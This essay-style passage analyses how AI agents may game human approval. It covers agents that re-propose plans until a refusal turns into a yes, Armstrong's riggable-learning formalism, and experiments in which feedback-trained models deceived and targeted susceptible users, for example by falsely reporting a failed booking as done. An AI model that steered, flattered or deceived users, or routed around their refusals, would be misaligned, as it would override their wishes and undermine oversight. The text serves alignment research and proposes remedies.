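Language models that review the same work often share mistakes. In data from eight such judges, Iyengar found that a third of all wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced that share by about a quarter. He proved that when a system can make unlimited attempts, extra votes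 make an accepted answer less trustworthy if they increase the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Requiring every reviewer to agree would be stricter than a majority vote, but it would also block more good plans.

The second reviewer's independence may not last. If the agent learns from both reviewers' verdicts, its search will favour plans whose flaws both of them miss. A reviewer whose verdicts never reach the agent or its training would better measure how many bad plans get through.

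### Counting refusals as evidence

An agent that keeps asking until it hears yes also misjudges the evidence, because it counts only the last answer. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent sure that the manager would be happy to lose the old drafts, and it proposes five plans that differ only in how they remove the drafts. She refuses four and approves the fifth. With the error rates above (she approves 90 per cent of good plans and 1 per cent of bad ones), the agent will be 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is acceptable if it counts only the approval, but it should be only 8 per cent sure if it counts all five answers, because one mistaken approval is more likely than four mistaken refusals.

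This remedy addresses the selection directly by making each further yes less persuasive. But it is hard to decide which plans a refusal covers. If it covers only the exact plan she saw, the agent will move on to the nearest substitute, and if it covers every change to the drafts, the agent can't even rename them. Users also don't always mean the same thing by "deny". One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had carried on by another route after several refusals. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary they had tried to set. Yet an agent that finds a way to do the job without the sensitive file is often doing what the user hoped.

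Present agents don't reliably draw even the narrow conclusion. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested agents whose actions had to pass a formally verified rule checker. After a bare refusal, the small model Qwen3.5-2B often repeated the same call, averaging 1.9 attempts per denied action. When the checker also reported what was missing, the average fell to 1.4. Repeating a call gained the agent nothing because the checker's rules were fixed, but a person asked twice might approve by mistake. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool returned a refusal instead of results for questions it could not answer. Three agents then declined to answer 84 per cent of the time, up from 24, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't test refusals from a user, which should carry more weight than a search tool's.

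The agent could ask the manager what her refusal covers: "Is the problem deleting these drafts, or losing them by any method?" Her answer would take a few seconds and would rule out the archive that empties itself after thirty days, provided the agent recognises the archive as another way of losing the drafts.

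## When a learner gains by steering the answer

An agent that keeps proposing plans until the manager says yes has a fixed goal, and her answers decide only how it may pursue that goal. If her answers also decide what the goal is, the agent has another reason to influence them, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Suppose the agent scores itself on how closely the folder matches whatever she says she wants. Emptying the folder takes one command, while sorting 3,000 files takes hours and will produce mistakes. The agent will score higher if she says she wants the folder nearly empty, so it gains by asking questions that lead her to say so.

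Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, treats the incentive to steer the user as the default. Unless its designers prevent it, a system that takes its tasks from a user will predict greater success when she gives it easier instructions, and so will gain by steering her toward them. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) named the problem, in which an agent that learns its values has a motive to manipulate the process that selects them.

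### Cake or death

The standard example comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012). An agent thinks the right goal is equally likely to be giving people cake or giving them death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death is worth 1 point if it serves the right goal and nothing otherwise. The agent can ask its programmer which goal is right without losing points, and the answer will settle the matter.

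Armstrong first considered an agent that judges the future by its present values, which are split evenly between cakes and deaths. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. If it asks, it will end up either making one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

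The obvious repair is to judge each outcome by the goal the agent will by then know to be right. One cake after the answer "cake" is worth 1 point, and three deaths after the answer "death" are worth 3. Asking is now worth 2 points on average, so the agent asks.

The repaired agent fails once it can predict the programmer's answer. If it predicts "cake", asking leads to one cake and 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it remains officially undecided and can still collect 1.5 points for three deaths, because its values change only when it hears the answer. A comment on *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, Armstrong's 2014 follow-up, compares this to a child who takes a cookie without asking because he knows his mother would say no.

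An agent that chooses its own words can do more than avoid the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral question gets the answer "cake" nine times in ten, while a seductive one gets "death" nine times in ten. Satisfying "cake" pays 1 point and satisfying "death" pays 10. If the agent takes every answer at face value, the neutral question is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

and the seductive question is worth

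0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1

The difference in payoffs is enough to make the agent ask the manipulative question, even if nobody designed it to prefer death or deception.

An agent that can choose whom to ask can still steer the answer, even if it can't control the wording of the question. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, also by Armstrong, 100 people called Harry would answer "cake" and one called Gertrude would answer "death". The agent can ask any of them, but first it must create 1,000 new people, in any mix of Harrys and Gertrudes. Requiring it to ask someone at random would not help much, because if it created only Gertrudes, a random person would answer "death" 91 per cent of the time. The folder agent could do something similar on a small scale by asking the one colleague who hates clutter.

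### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong's early remedy was a condition on the agent's beliefs. For any goal u and any two actions a and b, the agent should expect to end up equally confident in u:

expected P(u is right), given a = expected P(u is right), given b

The agent may still ask a question that will remove all its doubt, as long as it can't predict the answer. If it already knows that the programmer would say "cake", the condition requires it to value cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

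In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) built a general theory on this idea. Their agent takes a series of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is its history, h. A learning process is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the history is complete. This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both an agent that asks its user what she wants and one that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it.

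A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent ends up with is the same for every policy π, a policy being a way of choosing actions:

Σ P(h | π) × [Σ P(R | h) × R] does not depend on π

The outer sum runs over complete histories, and the inner sum runs over reward functions. The condition must hold from the start and from every later point. The process is riggable if some policy can shift the average.

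An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Let μ stand for everything about the world that the agent's actions can't change, including what each person would say if asked. There must be a fixed rule, P(R | μ), that says which reward function is right in each possible world, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's history matters only through P(μ | h), its beliefs about which world it is in, so an answer is only evidence about something already settled. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect its own investigations to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction.

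Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child will score 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's. The rule "do what the parent says" can fall under any of the definitions, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
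| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same settled fact |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is always 50%, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

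The middle case is influenceable because no fixed rule can make two different careers right in the same world. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in that world. But if the child asks the father instead, the child becomes certain that medicine is right, so medicine must also be right in that world.

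### Why a riggable learner may accept a certain loss

Now suppose that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that under either reward function the child loses 1 point for asking the mother.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score by the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is the better choice under both reward functions. But a child who asks the mother will use the banker's reward function and score 9, while a child who asks the father will use the doctor's and score 1. The child compares these scores and asks the mother. The score is higher only because the banker's reward function is more generous.

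Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable learner never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also showed that, for any riggable process, some way of swapping the reward functions makes the best policy accept one. So a given riggable learner may behave sensibly, but only because the payoffs happen not to favor such a loss.

They also trained simulated robots on a version of the example. Money lay one square north of the robot and a stethoscope one square south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east, and the robot lost 0.1 points for each step. The standard robot gave both careers equal weight until it reached a parent, then adopted whichever career that parent named. A second robot pursued the career the mother would have named if asked, which the researchers treated as the correct goal.

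| Parents' answers | What the standard robot did | Score it expected | Score by the correct goal | Second robot's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided both parents and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
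| Both the same, either equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the robot has ample evidence that it should become a doctor, but it avoids the conversation that would commit it to that. The first row shows the opposite fault. The robot already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over and asks her anyway, because it gets the full 10 points only if she answers. The extra steps lower its score under both reward functions. An onlooker might think the robot was unusually conscientious about consulting people.

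### Steering that leaves the average unchanged

The robot in the third row never changed the odds of ending up as a banker, yet it pursued the wrong career whenever the parents disagreed. Armstrong's earlier essay *Reward function learning the learning process* gives a more absurd example, in which a robot asks an infant instead of an adult because the infant is closer, and the infant answers at random. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing these processes to drugs in medical trials. An unriggable process is like a drug with no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable one is like a drug with no effect on any patient.

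A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that an agent can gain by changing its reward even when the average over possible rewards stays the same. A coin toss decides whether the agent will play white or black, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the reward, so that it earns the point for losing instead. Either way, the reward has a 50 per cent chance of favouring white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

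Statements that mix goals with facts cause similar trouble. In Armstrong's 2014 follow-up, the agent doesn't know whether cake or death is right. One of them is easy and always succeeds, and the other is hard and succeeds one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it acts at random, it scores 0.275 points on average. Then someone it trusts says that the right goal is the hard one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the condition on beliefs about goals is satisfied. But the agent can now score at most 0.1, so it would have preferred to silence the speaker. Armstrong proposed extending the condition to combined statements about goals and facts. He thought this was probably sufficient, but noted that he had thought the same about the simpler condition.

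The 2020 paper shows that every unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The uninfluenceable equivalent can look strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, if both would answer "banker", the right reward function under the equivalent process is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The algebra works, because averaging this with an even mixture of the two careers gives exactly the banker's, but nobody would say this reward function is what the parents want.

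Common sense is also a poor guide to which procedures are safe. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the paper, describes two guards, one honest and one who always lies. An agent could ask one at random and treat the answer as true, or it could first establish which guard is honest and then trust that guard's answer. The careless procedure is uninfluenceable, since it depends only on what the chosen guard would have said, although the agent will often learn the wrong thing. The careful procedure is riggable because the agent can avoid ever becoming sure which guard is honest, or gain control of the honest one before asking.

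An uninfluenceable learning process can still be a bad one. Armstrong points out that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" qualifies, as does a goal that never changes. Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, used a fixed goal to criticize the definition in a comment on the informal account. An agent with the fixed goal of making its teacher smile has an uninfluenceable learning process, but also a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that make people smile. Holtman thought the name did not fit the mathematical property, which needed further constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the world. The definition protects the link between facts and goals, but it does not limit what an agent will do to people in pursuit of a given goal.

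### The Bayesian objection

Several researchers have replied that an agent reasoning properly about evidence would have no reason to steer the answer. The fullest exchange followed Armstrong's (2016) *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person knows the reward function and a machine tries to maximise it while learning what it is. Armstrong argued that such a machine would have the usual incentive to manipulate the person, because if it could predict and control her behaviour, it could make her confirm whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy.

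Paul Christiano disagreed. He wrote that in the usual models, the person's preferences exist before the machine acts, and her words are evidence about them. Suppose the machine pressures her into saying that she likes death. If it understands that its own pressure produced the words, it learns nothing about her preferences from them. If it doesn't understand this, it can't foresee that pressure would work, so it has no reason to apply any. Christiano said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared.

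The cake-or-death numbers support his claim if we add a response model. Assume that nine people in ten want cake and that everyone answers the neutral question truthfully. Everyone who wants death answers "death" to the seductive question, and so do eight in nine of those who want cake, which again makes "death" the answer nine times in ten. An agent that knows this will treat "death" in reply to the seductive question as weak evidence, with only an 11 per cent chance of being true.

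| | Taking answers at face value | Allowing for the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No question | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral question | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Seductive question | 9.1 | 1.1 |

The agent that accounts for how wording affects the answer chooses the neutral question, because it gains only by learning what the person wants. But it is still not a safe agent. Without asking, it would choose death on a one-in-ten chance that death is right, because the payoff would be ten times as large. Bayesian learning removes the motive to manipulate, but it doesn't fix a designer's poor choice of scale for the two goals.

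Jessica Taylor, commenting as "jessicata", gave a similar example in which a machine assigns a 40 per cent chance to a person liking heroin. Giving her heroin is worth 5 points if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, so the average is −1. The machine also wrongly assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not someone has just given them heroin. This poor model of addiction does no harm here, because the machine expects to learn the same amount either way and so doesn't give her heroin.

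Taylor then worked out that a machine would need two contradictory models to misbehave, an accurate one for predicting what people say and a naive one for interpreting it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will ask for more, while the second treats the user's words as 80 per cent reliable. The machine calculates that giving her heroin would leave it 73 per cent sure that she likes it, so it values doing so at about 2.3 points instead of −1. Taylor thought this design was odd and that nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn values.

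Armstrong replied that she had misread him. In his version, the machine assumes that people always act rationally, sees that they take more heroin after someone forces it on them, and concludes that they like heroin when someone forces it on them. That reward function fits all the evidence, so the machine isn't deceiving itself about anything it can observe. Christiano accepted that a machine with a bad enough model of people would perform badly, and he doubted that anyone would build a good one.

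I think Christiano and Taylor are right on the narrow point that a single coherent model with fixed preferences gives no reward for steering, but both conditions must hold. Armstrong's later essay *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out that somebody still has to supply the assumptions that connect behaviour to preferences. The design that Taylor found odd, which combines an accurate predictor of people's responses with a naive interpreter of them, now looks familiar. A language model learns from vast amounts of text how people respond to different phrasings. If developers then train it by rewarding every thumbs-up, they combine that predictive ability with an interpretation that takes responses at face value.

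### Preferences that the learner can change

The objection also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. If the agent can change what the manager wants, her later answer may be sincere, and no response model will detect it as false.

Suppose the user now rates keeping her old drafts at 6 and deleting them at 0. The agent could fill her search results with drafts for several weeks, until she came to hate the sight of them. She would then rate keeping them at 2 and deleting them at 10.

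| Whose ratings count | Leave her alone and keep the drafts | Change her mind and delete them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hers at the start | 6 | 0 |
| Hers at the end | 6 | 10 |

An agent that aims for high ratings from the user at the end will change her mind. Using her initial ratings prevents that but ties her to opinions she may have outgrown. A more cautious agent might act only when both her initial and final ratings favour the action. It would leave the drafts alone, but it would also never introduce her to a filing system that she would dislike today and love within a month.

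In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for changing them in ways people wouldn't want. They compared eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too averse to risk. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. In Armstrong's terms, "what she wanted on Monday" can be an uninfluenceable target, but "what she will want in the end" can't be if the agent helps to determine it.

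### Models trained on their users' feedback

In an experiment from the same year, language models learned to steer people without any explicit plan to do so. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users in conversations about tasks such as booking travel and giving personal advice. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings, for example by claiming that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest.

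Manipulation aimed only at susceptible users is harder to catch than general dishonesty. If 2 per cent of conversations involve a susceptible user, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to screen out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated and the researchers decided which ones were susceptible, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

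Real feedback has since caused a milder version. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this might have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. That fits the incentive, but it isn't evidence that the model singled out particular users.

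### Taking away the reason to steer

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on an answer that the agent can't affect. They imagine a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever will be written there in an hour can easily rig the goal by writing something itself, which it couldn't do if told to maximise what was written there an hour ago. The agent could instead be told to maximise what would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on. It can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what would have been there if it had stayed off.

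For the folder, the goal might be whatever the manager would have said if a colleague had asked her plainly on Monday, before the agent started. The agent could still ask her questions, but it would treat her replies as evidence of what she would have said on Monday. This assumes that it can infer an answer nobody ever gave, which again raises the problem of predicting people, over which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. It also assumes that Monday's answer was good enough. If she realises on Wednesday that she needs the drafts for her annual review, the method ignores that need unless she would have thought of it on Monday. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. In his earlier essay, Armstrong suggested that the benefits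 of human feedback might justify a little rigging.

Designers could instead give the agent a bonus for neutral wording. With the numbers above, a bonus of 7.2 points would bring both questions to 9.1, leaving the agent indifferent between them. Armstrong explored this sort of indifference in his 2015 paper. Setting the bonus this way assumes that designers can calculate what the agent would gain by steering. An indifferent agent also has no reason to avoid manipulation, so designers would want the neutral question to score slightly higher.

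Another approach is to have one component plan what to do with the folder and a separate one write the questions, with the writer's reward independent of how easy the resulting goal is. This assumes that the planner has no influence over the writer. If developers train the two together on the final score, the writer will learn which phrasings help the planner, much as a single agent would. The planner must also have no influence over whether, when or whom to ask. Otherwise it can avoid asking any questions, as the robot with two doctor-minded parents did.

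The writer still needs a way to measure how good a question is. Deng and colleagues could score questions on information because they already knew the user's true goal in training. When nobody knows the goal, the score depends entirely on the response model. With the cake-or-death numbers, both questions get a 90–10 split of answers. An agent that takes answers at face value scores both at 0.47 bits, so it has no reason to prefer the neutral one. An agent that allows for the wording scores the neutral question at 0.47 bits and the seductive one at less than 0.02. Even the right response model doesn't help if the question changes what the user wants, because her new preference is real and she reports it accurately.

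A related approach is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA, which rewards each action for how promising an overseer thinks it is, rather than for what happens later. In their tests, it prevented the multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training had produced. Applied to queries, the method would not reward the agent for the easy goal that a question led to. It assumes that the overseer can recognise a good question before seeing the result and isn't swayed by the same wording as the user.

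Fixed wordings remove much of the agent's freedom to steer the answer. A designer could write one template for deletion requests, stating how many files would be deleted and how many have no other copy. But the disease experiment suggests that there may be no neutral way to word some choices. If the designer offers two templates, the agent will use the one that favors the answer it prefers. Choosing the template at random prevents this. In the cake-or-death example, every question would then be worth 5.5 points, whatever the agent preferred. The wording would still sway the answers, but the agent wouldn't control the direction. The designer also has to control the order and timing of questions, because an agent with a neutral template could still wait to ask until five minutes before the manager's next meeting.

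A penalty for changing the user's preferences targets the harm directly. The agent compares what the user wants after talking to it with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing, and loses points for any difference. This assumes that the agent can measure the first and predict the second. The penalty also treats every change as bad, including those she would be grateful for.

### Manipulation, explanation and advice

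A better penalty would apply only to manipulation, but that requires defining manipulation. In his 2016 essay, Armstrong doubted that formal definitions of terms such as "bias" would help. A learner has to decide which parts of a person's behaviour reflect her knowledge, her biases or her preferences, and if it benefits from one conclusion, it can draw those boundaries to reach it. For example, the agent could decide that the manager's attachment to her drafts is a bias, so that talking her out of it counts as correcting a mistake. If the attachment is a preference, talking her out of it is manipulation, and her behaviour alone can't show which it is.

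Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, is more pessimistic in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks that people judge manipulation by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we say that the action was Bob's. This works as long as we treat free will as having no causes of its own. But a person's deepest wishes depend on her biology and surroundings, and an AI that understood her well enough would see such causes behind all her choices. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

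Byrnes then considers possible substitutes. Max Harms had proposed the penalty on any change in values as a stopgap, and admitted that it would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what someone wants, though he later added that he might have overstated the point. Under another standard, manipulation means pushing a person away from what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, while helping her towards that conclusion is counsel. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to care about something so abstract.

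The proposal Byrnes likes best is that the AI should have no preference about what the person ends up wanting. It would give her relevant information without trying to steer her opinions. He still rejects this because he needs AI that can teach people difficult truths, and he doesn't believe a system can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. It has to notice her confusion and look for a better explanation. That means optimising what she believes, and her beliefs affect what she wants.

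I find this convincing about teaching, but less so about asking. An agent explaining why a plan is dangerous has to aim at a particular belief, but it can ask which layout the manager prefers without aiming at either answer. Queries can therefore be tested without a theory of free will, by asking whether the agent would have chosen the same words if the other answer had been easier to satisfy. The seductive question in the cake-or-death example fails this test, because the agent would drop it if cake were worth 10 and death 1. Developers could run the test by swapping the rewards and seeing whether the wording changes.

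Approval requests fall in between, because the agent has to explain the consequences before it can fairly ask for a decision. Developers could score an explanation on whether people can then correctly say what will happen to the files, and never on how many approve. Byrnes would answer that understanding and wanting are too entangled to fully separate, and he is right that a well-chosen set of true facts can lead almost anyone to a particular decision. Someone other than the agent therefore has to choose which facts the test covers. If it covered only numbers and dates, the manager could get full marks without learning that the monthly report depends on "temp".
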